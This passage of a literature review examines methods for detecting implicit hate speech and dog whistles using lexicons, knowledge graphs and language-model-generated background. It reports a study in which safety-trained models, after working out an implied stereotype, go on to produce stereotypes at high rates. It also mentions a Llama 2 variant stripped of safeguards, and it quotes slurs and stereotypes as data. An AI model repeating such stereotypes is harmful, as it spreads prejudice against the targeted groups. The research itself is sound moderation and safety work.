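Later studies have looked at terms that no glossary contains. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested whether programs given a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts could find the rest. The best simple word-vector model had an F-score of 5.9 out of 100 on Reddit posts and 2.5 on tweets. The researchers' own system searched for posts similar to those with known terms, then used a language model or keyword extractor to pick out candidates. It improved on earlier methods by 2 to 20 points. These scores may be somewhat too low, because real dog whistles missing from the reference list counted as mistakes.

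Language models explain a term much better when given examples of how people use it. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied insiders' language on two extremist forums, one misogynistic and one white supremacist. They asked Llama 3.3, an open model, to define terms such as "tallcel" (a tall member of the misogynistic "incel" community). The model correctly defined 44.7% of the terms from the incel forum when given only a general description of insiders' language, and 90.3% when given fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term.

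The added text helped far more clearly here than MixGEN's triples did. The model could hardly have learned what "tallcel" means from ten random posts, so the content of the posts it was given must have mattered. On the white supremacist forum the best result was only 73.5%, perhaps because its members use more acronyms and symbols, whose meanings are hard to guess from a sentence. Examples can also mislead. For one term that is also the name of a helicopter, all ten posts were about helicopters.

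Recognizing that a word is insiders' language is also a different task from defining it. When the models had to recognize such words, example posts led them to label more words as insiders' language, so they found more real terms but also raised more false alarms.

Another approach describes how codes work without listing any. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, described 11 techniques, such as changing a word's spelling, using a similar-sounding word or replacing a name with emoji. They tested the descriptions on 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The posts contained all kinds of coded language, much of it meant to get past moderation and not necessarily about any group.

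| Macro F1 | No descriptions | With the 11 techniques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

A list of techniques wasn't enough by itself. An older list, made for disguised names in Chinese, lowered all three models' scores, possibly because it led them to miss codes it didn't describe.

### Why this knowledge isn't common sense, and why it dates

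ConceptNet is a poor place to look for dog whistles because it records common sense, which nearly everyone in a community shares, while a dog whistle works only as long as most of the public doesn't know the code. A language model may not learn the code in training either. De Kock and colleagues point out that developers often remove toxic text from training data, which makes a model less likely to produce such language but may also leave it less able to understand it.

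Knowledge of dog whistles also goes out of date, because they depend on secrecy. Once outsiders recognise a term, insiders can no longer plausibly deny its hidden meaning and have a reason to replace it. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced one example in speeches to Congress. In 1988, an advertisement for George Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. The politicians who mentioned Horton that year were very conservative. Critics soon denounced the advertisement as racist, liberals increasingly mentioned Horton in their speeches, and his name stopped working as a dog whistle.

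A term can lose its coded meaning, as Horton's name did, or gain a new one, as "terrorist" did on Reddit, so glossary entries and a model's training data both need dates. Recent posts can supply some of the meanings missing from the glossary or training data if a program can identify which word to look up.

### The same word in another country

The meaning of a post depends on place as well as time. Lee and colleagues found that people in five countries often disagreed about the same English posts. A word may also have a hostile meaning in only one country. For *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*, Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2023) asked 13 people in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya for terms that often appear in hateful posts there. The resulting HATELEXICON has 261 entries, including slurs, names of targeted groups and neutral words.

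Some of the slurs would look harmless to an outsider. In India, "peaceful" can be a slur for Muslims. In Germany, "Goldstücke" ("gold pieces") can be a sneering name for refugees. The annotators marked 18 of the 50 German entries as both neutral and a slur, so a reader of these terms needs to know the local meaning and judge whether the writer intends it.

The researchers then used the lexicon to choose training posts for a small hate speech classifier. They trained one version on randomly chosen posts and another on every available post that contained a listed slur or group name, topped up with random ones.

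| F1 | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| 64 random posts | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 64 posts chosen with the lexicon | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 96 random posts | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 96 posts chosen with the lexicon | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| All 128 posts | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The lexicon helped a little in every comparison, but scores varied by up to 5.6 points between samples, so the German gains could easily be due to chance. The last row is also hard to reconcile with the idea that local knowledge improved the scores, because the full set contained all 96 chosen posts, plus 32 with no listed terms, and still scored lower. Perhaps the higher proportion of posts with slurs and group names helped the classifier.

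The techniques for making codes may transfer between languages better than the codes do. Firoozfar and colleagues also tested their 11 descriptions, unchanged, on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps. All three models again scored higher with the descriptions than with any of the older lists or with no list.

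## Background and interpretations written by a language model

A program that relies on a knowledge graph, an encyclopedia or a glossary has to find something in the post to look up. A language model can instead read the whole post and write down what a reader would need to know. This could work even for the hiring sentence, which names nobody.

Reading the whole post also helps a language model identify names. For the tweet about "trump" and foreign workers, REL fetched a description of trump cards. Brook and Markov gave the same tweet to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap Google model that has since been superseded. Gemini wrote about Donald Trump's use of temporary work visas to staff his properties, and added that critics wanted him to hire Americans.

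### Background or interpretation

A model can write neutral background, which supplies premises and leaves the inference to the reader, or an interpretation, which states what the post implies. For the hiring sentence, the two might look like this (both are invented):

| | Text added to the post |
|---|---|
| Background | Some employers set targets for hiring women. Opponents often argue that employers meet these targets by lowering their standards. |
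| Interpretation | The speaker implies that women are less qualified than men. |

In the notation used earlier, the background is part of K and the interpretation is I. Classification is much easier when the classifier receives the interpretation, because the interpretation states the stereotype explicitly. If the classifier's score rises, the improvement is mostly due to the model that made the inference, and we learn little about whether the classifier can use background knowledge.

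### Asking GPT-3.5 what a post implies

In *Improving Covert Toxicity Detection by Retrieving and Generating References*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested interpretations with the version of GPT-3.5 available in June 2023. They first gave the model a post and the instruction "Extract all the implied meaning of a post." Then they gave it the post and its own answer, and asked whether the post might contain implicit hate.

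They compared this with asking the question directly and with adding "Let's think step by step." None of these methods involved training on labelled posts. The table gives F1 for the hateful class on Latent Hatred and on Hatemoji, a set of short statements that use emoji.

| Method | Latent Hatred | Hatemoji |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.593 | 0.873 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.572 | 0.845 |
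| Interpretation first | 0.615 | 0.875 |

About 34% of the Latent Hatred posts were hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.51. A score of 0.615 is therefore a modest result. Interpretations made almost no difference on Hatemoji, where most of the hateful content is explicit once the reader understands the emoji.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered both scores, although it usually helps with mathematics and logic. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues counted any answer without a "yes" as a no, and a model that weighs both sides at length may be more likely to end up undecided.

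They also tried web search, using the whole post as a Google query and giving GPT-3.5 the descriptions of the top five results. Interpretations scored 2.1% higher than search. Search therefore scored about 0.594 if the 2.1% is a difference in points, or about 0.602 if it is a ratio, which is at most a point above asking the model directly.

One of the posts says "that fake fearless girl statue funded by wall street bankers will stay up", referring to a statue of a girl in New York's financial district. In the paper's illustration, GPT-3.5 is unsure whether the post is hateful when given search results that connect the statue with feminism. It answers "hate" when given an interpretation that the statue is a marketing ploy and not a genuine symbol of female empowerment. But a feminist could make the same complaint, so the interpretation doesn't obviously justify the answer.

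More specific questions worked better still, and the most useful interpretations came from asking whether a post contained features such as irony or dark humour, and for an explanation if it did. Asking about the post's sentiment did poorly, probably because a cheerful or angry tone doesn't reliably indicate whether a post is prejudiced.

Lee and colleagues then trained two smaller classifiers on the posts, with and without GPT-3.5's interpretations. With the interpretations, F1 rose from 0.683 to 0.709 for BERT-base and from 0.733 to 0.742 for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large did better with the post alone than BERT-base did with an interpretation.

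### Label leakage

Latent Hatred already includes implied statements written by people, but using them as the added text would cause label leakage, meaning that the input would reveal the answer the model is supposed to predict. ElSherief and colleagues collected these statements only for posts already labelled as implicitly hateful, so the annotators knew the label when they wrote them.

Lee and colleagues checked how much this matters by giving GPT-3.5 different inputs for posts labelled as implicitly hateful.

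| Input | Posts correctly flagged |
|---|---|
| Post and human-written implied statement | 98% |
| Human-written implied statement only | 98% |
| Post and GPT-3.5's interpretation | 88% |
| GPT-3.5's interpretation only | 78% |

GPT-3.5 did just as well without seeing the post when it was given a human-written statement of what the post implied. A new post comes with neither a label nor an implied statement, so a system tested this way would seem far better than it is.

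The annotators' knowledge of the label may not explain the whole 98%. The implied statements follow a pattern in which some group does or is something, as Lin describes. A sentence such as "women are less qualified" would probably be flagged whoever wrote it. To separate the two effects, people would have to write down what both harmful and harmless posts imply, without seeing any labels.

GPT-3.5 wasn't given the official labels, so its interpretations can't leak them in this way, but they can still convey its own judgment of the post. A moderation system could legitimately use that judgment, because it could get one for a new post too. However, any gain might then come from adding a second judgment rather than from background knowledge.

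The percentages also hide false alarms, because every post in this test was hateful and flagging everything would have scored 100%. Suppose that GPT-3.5, using its own interpretations, also flagged 88% of the hateful posts in the full test set. Its F1 there was 0.615, which gives a precision of

P = 0.615 × 0.88 / (2 × 0.88 − 0.615) ≈ 0.47

At that precision, it would have flagged about half of the harmless posts. This may be partly due to the prompt, since "Extract all the implied meaning" assumes there is one and could encourage a model to find it in an innocent remark. Some of the false alarms may also be labeling errors in the corpus. When Lee and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-3.5 disagreed with the official label, they often found it hard to say which was right.

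### Four ways to add Gemini's background

Brook and Markov describe asking Gemini for objective background information about the people and events relevant to each post, and about any implicit meanings or rhetorical devices. They say that, to reduce leakage, they didn't mention hate speech in the prompt or reveal that a classifier would use the text.

Asking for implicit meanings is already asking for interpretation. Two versions of the paper also describe the prompt differently. One describes it as unrelated to hate speech, while the other prints a prompt telling Gemini that its context is meant to help identify hateful tweets. Both versions report the same scores for the generated background, so it's unclear which prompt produced them.

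The classifier was a small neural network like Lin's. It read vectors from a newer version of Sentence-BERT, which the researchers left unchanged during training. They tried four ways of combining the background with the post:

1. Append & Embed puts the background after the post and encodes them as one text.
2. Embed & Concat encodes them separately and places the two vectors side by side, so the network reads 1,536 numbers instead of 768.
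3. Context-Embed turns the background into one vector and inserts it before the vectors for the post's words, partway through the encoding.
4. LLM Enhance asks Gemini to rewrite the post with the background worked in, and encodes the new version.

They tested all four on 21,480 posts from Latent Hatred, including the explicitly hateful ones, and on MAMI, a collection of 10,995 memes, half of them misogynous. The table gives macro F1, averaged over ten runs.

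| | Tweets: hateful or not | Tweets: type of implicit hate | Memes: misogynous or not | Memes: type of misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post or meme only | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia descriptions found by REL | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| ConceptNet vectors | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Gemini classifies directly | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Background, Append & Embed | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
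| Background, Embed & Concat | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Background, Context-Embed | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Background, LLM Enhance | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Embed & Concat raised the score for detecting hateful tweets by 3 points. It probably did better than Append & Embed because it keeps the background from outweighing the post, as the Wikipedia descriptions may have done in Lin's test. The average post had 17 tokens and the average background text had 78, so the post contributes only about 18% of the result when the two are encoded as one text.

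On the tweets, LLM Enhance and Context-Embed both did worse than using the post alone. LLM Enhance changes the writer's wording, which also changes some of the evidence. Context-Embed may have done worse because the encoder had never learned to process a paragraph compressed into the place of a single word.

### Comparing like with like

The gap between 0.75 and REL's 0.70 exaggerates the value of generated text, because Brook and Markov combined the two with the post differently. They appended REL's descriptions to the post, and Gemini's background scored 0.73 when appended the same way. They concatenated the ConceptNet vectors with the post's vector, and the generated background scored only one point higher when added that way.

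Generated background has a clearer advantage in sorting implicit hate by type. Adding Wikipedia descriptions lowered Lin's score on this task by 11 points. In the rerun, it lowered the score by 4 points, with the loss spread over all six classes, while adding Gemini's background raised the score by 2.

One version of the study also had Gemini write about only the names in a post. With this text, the classifier using Embed & Concat scored 0.73 for detecting hateful tweets and 0.46 for sorting them by type, compared with 0.75 and 0.53 with background on the whole post. Because the same model wrote both kinds of text and the classifier received them in the same way, this is good evidence that reading the whole post helps, although posts without names received no background in the names-only condition.

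Gemini did worse when it classified tweets itself than when it supplied background for the trained network. That isn't too surprising, since the network was trained on about 17,000 labelled posts and could learn the boundary between labels in this corpus.

Gemini's score of 0.26 for type of implicit hate is a poor measure of its ability, because the prompt named the classes without defining them. Gemini scored 0.60 on white grievance, nearly matching the 0.61 of the network trained on posts alone, but it scored 0.08 on incitement, where the network scored 0.53. In Latent Hatred, incitement includes promoting a hate group or showing off its strength, which few people would guess from the word.

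### Why background helped more with memes

For the memes, Gemini extracted the text, described the picture in one sentence and wrote the background. The classifier received only this text. All four ways of adding background raised the score for detecting misogyny by 4 to 6 points, but Gemini scored slightly higher by answering directly.

Gemini had access to the picture when it wrote the background, whereas a classifier without the background had only the one-sentence description. So some of the gain may come from a fuller description of the picture rather than from knowledge about the world.

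The background could also include a judgement of the meme. One meme shows a woman in heels looking at a car engine, with the words "What am I looking at? This isn't the kitchen". Gemini explained that the joke was "based on a sexist stereotype that a woman's place is in the kitchen". This is an interpretation, and a classifier could get the right answer just by noticing the word "sexist". If many of the texts were like this, the classifier was largely repeating Gemini's judgement, which would explain why its score of 0.85 is so close to Gemini's 0.86.

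The trained classifier with background scored 3 points higher than Gemini at sorting misogynous memes by type. The prompt again gave Gemini only the names of the categories.

### When background makes a warning look hateful

Brook and Markov also looked at mistakes that the classifier made with background from Embed & Concat but not without it.

| | Tweets | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| New misses | 158 | 68 |
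| New false alarms | 187 | 63 |
| Share of test set | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The background must have corrected more predictions than it spoiled, since the overall scores rose. If accuracy on the tweets rose by the same 3 points as macro F1, the background corrected about 470 predictions and spoiled 345. Training the same network twice would also change some predictions, so the background may not be responsible for all 345 errors.

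In one false alarm, the classifier labelled as hateful a tweet that began "this is what becoming a groyper does to your life". Brook and Markov read the tweet as a warning about joining a far-right group. Gemini's explanation was that groypers are a white nationalist movement with antisemitic views, and that the tweet was probably about the consequences of getting involved.

Gemini's reading of the tweet seems right, so better background wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake. The classifier probably reacted to terms such as "white supremacist" regardless of the writer's attitude, as Lin's did to "rally".

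Gemini may have given the word a meaning it acquired later. The tweets in Latent Hatred date from 2015 to 2017, but the groypers became widely known as a movement only in 2019.

Brook and Markov suggest that prompting Gemini to relate its text to hate speech may have led it to invent hateful connections. That explanation fits the prompt that mentions hate speech, but not the neutral one.

Even neutral background can contain invented facts. For the post about Israeli Jews moving to Berlin, Gemini guessed that the hashtag "#swrm" referred to Südwestrundfunk, a German broadcaster, which looks doubtful because the broadcaster's abbreviation is SWR. When REL chooses the wrong Wikipedia page, a moderator can at least open the page and see the mistake, but a generated guess comes with no source to check.

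### When background hides open hate

Many of the new misses were short, openly hostile posts. Gemini added a definition of communism to "Fight me, communists", and the classifier stopped flagging the post. The official label is debatable, since the target is a political movement and the remark may not be serious.

A post that endorsed killing all Christians is a much clearer case. Gemini wrote that Christianity has a long and complex history, that Christians have been both perpetrators and victims of violence, and that such calls "are considered hate speech by many definitions". The classifier still missed the post, although the background came close to calling it hate speech.

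Brook and Markov think that long explanations can make the combined input seem more descriptive than hateful. In this case the explanation can't have diluted the post's vector, because Embed & Concat keeps the two vectors separate. The network must have given too much weight to the background, perhaps because the background's calm, encyclopedic tone resembled the text that accompanied harmless posts.

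One precaution is to classify the post alone first and add background only if the result is uncertain. This should catch most open hate, but it wouldn't help if the classifier were confidently wrong about a post that needed explaining. Brook and Markov propose a related solution, in which the system learns how much weight to give the background for each post.

The errors on memes show that wrong background can mislead the classifier and that correct background doesn't guarantee a correct label. Gemini mistook Bill Cosby for a character in another sitcom and interpreted a joke about a drugged drink as a warning against overindulgence, so the classifier missed the misogyny. In another case, Gemini correctly described a meme as supporting women's different choices, but the classifier flagged it as misogynistic. Brook and Markov suspect that the classifier had learned to associate words such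 as "feminism" and "empowerment" with mockery, which is common in this collection.

### A smaller gain for stronger classifiers

Cheremetiev and colleagues ran a similar test on Latent Hatred and found almost no benefit. They used a version of Llama 2 without the usual safeguards, so that it wouldn't refuse to discuss hateful posts, and asked for a neutral analysis of up to 150 words. In the prompt, they warned that the tweet might come from an extremist group and might contain sarcasm or stereotypes. They included this warning for harmless tweets too, so it couldn't reveal the label, but it may have made the model more likely to interpret any tweet as hateful.

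Their classifier was BERTweet, a model similar to BERT but trained on tweets. Its macro F1 rose from 77.06% to 77.34% with the generated text. Without that text, the standard deviation between runs was 0.63 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

All three studies published F1 for the hateful class, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Classifier | Post only | With generated text | Gain |
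|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT and a small network (Brook and Markov) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| BERT-base (Lee and colleagues) | 0.683 | 0.709 | 0.026 |
| BERTweet (Cheremetiev and colleagues) | 0.696 | 0.697 | 0.001 |
| RoBERTa-large (Lee and colleagues) | 0.733 | 0.742 | 0.009 |

The two weakest classifiers gained the most, perhaps because stronger classifiers had already learned much of what the generated text provides. But the studies used different selections of posts and different models to write the text, and four results are too few to establish a trend.

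Changing the encoder made more difference than adding text. Jasper, one of the newer encoders that Cheremetiev and colleagues tested, reached 0.739 on the hateful class using only the post. They didn't test whether generated background would improve that score.

### The missing test with unrelated text

Yadav and colleagues found that random triples helped BART about as much as relevant ones, so a gain from generated background needs to be compared with the gain from unrelated text. Brook and Markov don't report this comparison.

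Such a run can change how we interpret a result. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a language model to rate how natural a conversation sounded. Some versions learned to give only the rating, while others also learned to write an explanation or a string of random words. The table gives the squared error, averaged here over their seven test sets.

| Text learned along with the rating | Average error |
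|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

Real explanations worked best, but random words taken from them produced nearly half of the improvement. Without that comparison, all of the improvement would have seemed to come from the explanations' reasoning. The figures don't carry over to Brook and Markov's experiment, because their classifier read the added text and didn't have to write it.

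Their other results give some reason to think the content of the background mattered. Appending Wikipedia descriptions lowered the scores, so extra text isn't helpful in itself. They also left the encoder unchanged, so unrelated text can't have improved its training, as it may have done with BART.

However, averaged ConceptNet vectors for ordinary words raised the score by 2 points, compared with 3 for Gemini's background, even though the same kind of knowledge had lowered the scores in ElSherief and colleagues' tests. Perhaps the small network benefits from a second vector for the post's words, whether or not that vector supplies new facts.

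The simplest test would be to give each post the background written for a different post and train the network again. This would take little work or compute, because Brook and Markov published their code and Gemini's texts, and the network is small. If the score fell back to 0.72 or lower, the gain must depend on having the right background.

That still wouldn't show whether the useful part was the facts or Gemini's opinion of the post. To find out, researchers could replace the background with Gemini's one-word answer to whether the post is hateful. If the network again reached 0.75, Gemini's opinion alone would be enough to explain the gain. They could also delete every sentence that interprets or judges the post and keep only the facts. If the gain remained, that would be much better evidence that the classifier had used background knowledge.

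## Large language models of 2025 and 2026, with and without added facts

A model that can write the background knowledge needed to understand a post may not need to be given it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that recent models usually know the stereotype a text implies but don't always use that knowledge well. It's less clear whether added facts would help them, because the studies that add facts mostly test older models.

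### Recognising an implied stereotype and repeating it

*When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B without giving them any facts. No other study in this section used newer models. The researchers took everyday scenes from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and added a sentence implying a stereotype. In one of the milder scenes, a farm worker and a chemist went to school together, and the added sentence claims that it is always the chemist who did well.

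The models were good at working out what such a sentence takes for granted. All three annotators accepted 48 of 50 presuppositions as relevant to the scene. But relevance is a fairly easy standard to meet. The word "always" also comes close to stating the stereotype, whereas the hiring sentence is much less explicit about it.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied safety training, which is meant to stop models from producing stereotypes. They found that once a model had worked out the unstated assumption, it usually went on to produce related stereotypes about the same group. The table shows how often this happened on the BBQ scenes, compared with simply asking for more stereotypes.

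| | Direct request | After working out the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 85% |

More reasoning helped Claude only a little, and it still produced stereotypes 80% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. On posts from Latent Hatred, the four models' rates rose from 3–12% to 66–90%.

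These rates probably overstate the harm. A DeepSeek model judged whether each answer contained stereotypical, hateful or discriminatory content, and people nearly always agreed with its judgements. But a moderator's tool has to describe what a prejudiced speaker believes, and an accurate description also contains such content. Some of the published answers attribute the belief to the speaker, while others state it as fact, and the measure counts both.

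The models therefore have plenty of information about stereotypes, and another triple about chemists would add little. However, they sometimes fail to mark a stereotype as something some people believe.

### When a trait stands in for the group

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests whether models misuse stereotype knowledge in their answers. It compares questions that name a group with questions that only give a characteristic associated with it. To invent an example, a question might mention a hearing aid instead of old age. The ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is to say so. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answers lean towards the stereotype.

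| Ambiguous questions | Accuracy, group named | Accuracy, trait only | Bias, group named | Bias, trait only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

All five models did much worse when the question left out the group's name. When the question contained the answer, they got at least 95% right whether or not it named the group, so they had no general difficulty with the wording.

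The rise in bias for GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-7B is good evidence that they had learned the stereotypes. A model that doesn't associate a trait with a group should not favour the stereotyped answer. These two evidently made the association and then used it to draw a conclusion about a particular person. GPT-5-mini also lost more than half its accuracy, but its bias score fell slightly, so it seems to have guessed too readily without favouring the stereotype more than before.

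Unlike the work above, *SoftHateBench* (2026) measures how well models read someone else's text, using 4,745 texts about 28 target groups. Each text began as an openly hostile claim and was rewritten as a reasonable-sounding argument for the same conclusion. Specialised detectors, general language models and safety models all did worse on the rewritten versions. Part of that drop could come from rewrites that no longer clearly convey the original claim, because each text is labelled according to that claim.

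### Adapted embeddings

Another way to use what a model already knows is to train it to classify posts. Cheremetiev and colleagues did this with Jasper and three other general-purpose encoders, also called embedding models. They put a short instruction before each post ("classify the following in no hate or hate"), fed the encoder's output vector to a small neural network, and trained the encoder and network together. The models received no facts about the posts.

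The most interesting test is how well a classifier works on text from a source it was not trained on. The table gives macro F1 for classifiers trained only on Latent Hatred. DynaHate contains posts that people wrote to fool a classifier, and ToxiGen contains statements written by a language model.

| | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system on each dataset | 80.6 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
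| Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| Jasper (2 billion parameters) | 81.7 | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed (7 billion parameters) | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

On Latent Hatred, the best embedding model gained only about a point over earlier work, but on the other datasets NV-Embed gained 9 to 20 points. It scored 84.8 on ToxiGen, close to the 86.7 it reached after training on ToxiGen's own statements.

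The gap between NV-Embed and Qwen3-8B may come from NV-Embed's additional training to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, which may have made its knowledge easier for a classifier to use. The researchers also trained the two models with different settings, which could account for some of the gap. A difference in knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the models are similar in size and NV-Embed is built on Mistral 7B, an older model that probably contains less world knowledge.

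When Cheremetiev and colleagues left NV-Embed unchanged and trained only a small network on SBIC, it scored 85.6 on SBIC but 63.6 on Latent Hatred. Differences between the datasets, rather than missing knowledge, may be the main reason for the drop. The researchers counted an SBIC post as hateful if annotators found it offensive, while Latent Hatred has far less profanity and defines hate more narrowly. A classifier with the knowledge needed to interpret a post could therefore still mislabel it by applying SBIC's definition.

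*Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) trains smaller models with the implied statements that annotators wrote. BERT trained on SBIC's labels alone scored 59.7% on Latent Hatred, and adding the implied statements raised this to 61.8%. A version that appears to use altered copies of the posts in place of the implied statements scored 58.4%. Comparing the last two scores comes close to isolating the effect of the added knowledge, because only the extra text differs. The gain of two or three points is small compared with what a larger embedding model achieves from the posts alone.

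### What a lookup can find

The studies that supply facts to language models mostly use models released in 2023 and 2024, so they can't establish whether added facts would help Claude Opus 5.5. In the closest test on newer models, by Firoozfar and colleagues, descriptions of coded language raised macro F1 by 1 to 7 points.

Retrieval can help only if it finds something. Crescenzi and colleagues, whose retrieved texts didn't improve detection on English posts, also tested 1,120 misogynistic Italian comments left under news stories. Their program found a Wikipedia passage for only 3.4% of the English posts, so Wikipedia could hardly have changed the English results. It found one for 87.4% of the Italian comments, which often concerned a named person, while the English posts were more likely to be jokes about women in general.

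For the Italian comments, the story's headline was the most useful addition. With instructions in English, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 77.1% of the comments when given them alone and 89.1% when also given the headline. Adding text from the best retrieved source, two books on misogyny, raised this to 92.3%. As with the English posts, the test included no harmless comments. Isolating the effect of the added knowledge would require harmless comments and a run with headlines from unrelated stories.

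### Stereotypes retrieved from an ontology

A knowledge source organised by target group can help with posts that name no person or event. In *Unveiling Stereotypes*, Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues (2025) built one from Italian tweets for which annotators had already written down the target group and the implied stereotype. They used some of the tweets to fill a knowledge graph and kept the rest for testing.

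The graph follows an ontology, a formal scheme that defines what the graph can contain and how those things connect. Each stereotype belongs to a "situation", meaning one particular tweet. For example, the graph records that a certain tweet conveys the claim that immigrants are invading Italy, rather than recording the claim as fact. This gives each stereotype something close to the "believed by some" mark that ConceptNet's triples lack.

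For a new tweet, the system works in three steps.

1. It takes the target group from the annotators' labels.
2. It searches the graph for stereotypes in other tweets about that group and picks up to 20 at random.
3. It adds them to a prompt that already contains a few worked examples, and a language model writes the implied stereotype.

The baseline used worked examples without the retrieved stereotypes. The table compares it with the version that included them, using overlap scores and human ratings. Three of the researchers rated 50 outputs for similarity to the annotators' answer, and the last two columns show their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

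| | ROUGE, baseline | ROUGE, with graph | People, baseline | People, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.253 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.264 | 0.298 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.301 | 0.302 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The graph improved all three models' ROUGE scores and human ratings. Gemma gained the most on ROUGE and the least in the human ratings, while Mistral did the reverse. The raters' questions identified the system behind each output, so the raters may have expected the outputs made with the graph to be better.

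The comparison doesn't isolate knowledge, because the retrieved stereotypes came from the same corpus as the test answers. They could have shown the models how these annotators phrase things, and sometimes they probably contained the answer. Suppose that one stereotype makes up 10% of the entries about a group. The chance that it appears among 20 random picks is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If the supplied stereotypes include the correct answer, a model could copy it without working out what the tweet implies. Supplying 20 stereotypes about a different group with each tweet would show how much of the gain came from the phrasing alone. Leaving out any stereotype that matches the correct answer would show how much came from copying.

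The errors suggest that the models did little additional reasoning. For example, one tweet sarcastically says that even foreigners are welcome on a television programme that the writer considers pro-European propaganda. The output was that foreigners are welcome, both with and without the graph. When a group had many stereotypes in the graph, the models sometimes combined several into one vague answer. A new tweet also has no labelled target, so a working system would first have to identify the group. Many of the worst errors already involved confusion about whom a tweet was aimed at.

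### MetaTox and the price of fewer false alarms

Cuccarini and colleagues' system looks up one group at a time. MetaTox, from Zhao, Zhu and colleagues' *Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph* (2024), instead looks for connections between the things a post mentions, which ElSherief and colleagues had suggested might be necessary. It is meant to reduce both missed hate and false alarms.

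The graph was built from posts already labelled toxic. A language model explained why each post was toxic, turned its explanations into triples, and discarded those that didn't seem toxic. A clustering program then merged different names for the same thing. The toxic posts in Latent Hatred's training set produced 25,534 triples. Five annotators checked 100 triples from each of three such graphs and judged between 82% and 89% of them correct.

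For a new post, a language model lists the people, groups and ideas involved, and a program matches each to the closest entry in the graph. The program then finds the shortest path between each pair of entries. For the hiring sentence, this might be a path from "women" to "standards". It keeps the triples most similar to the post and adds them to the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy and false alarms but not misses. The misses can be worked out from

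accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false alarm rate)

where p is the share of hateful posts. The table assumes that p is 0.38 for Latent Hatred, a value that reproduces the published F1 scores almost exactly.

| | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B alone | 90% | 48% |
| Qwen with two similar toxic posts | 83% | 43% |
| Qwen with MetaTox | 51% | 12% |
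| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 97% | 78% |
| Llama with MetaTox | 74% | 34% |
| BERT trained on the corpus | 67% | 14% |

MetaTox greatly reduced false alarms but increased misses. Qwen failed to flag about half of the hateful posts with MetaTox, compared with a tenth without it. That trade may be worthwhile for a platform worried about removing harmless posts, but Zhao and colleagues set out to reduce both kinds of error.

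The prompt probably explains much of the change. It tells the model that a post is more likely to be harmless if the search finds no related triples. In one published example, a post tells people to forget "this white nationalist mess". Qwen alone wrongly flagged it. MetaTox filtered out the retrieved triples, so the model received no facts and got the right answer by following the prompt's instruction. The same instruction would make it miss a hateful post whose ideas aren't in the graph.

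Replacing the graph also made almost no difference. Qwen's accuracy on Latent Hatred was 73.4% with a graph built from ToxicSpans, a different collection of toxic comments, and 73.7% with the graph built from Latent Hatred itself. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that the knowledge transfers well, but the accuracies would also be similar if the instruction mattered more than the triples.

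Some of Qwen's improvement may be real. Zhao and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked hateful posts above harmless ones, a measure that doesn't depend on how readily the system flags posts. Qwen's score rose from 64.4 to 70.1, while Llama's rose only from 63.0 to 63.8. Testing whether the triples caused Qwen's gain would require replacing them with random ones in the same prompt, as Yadav and colleagues did with MixGEN.

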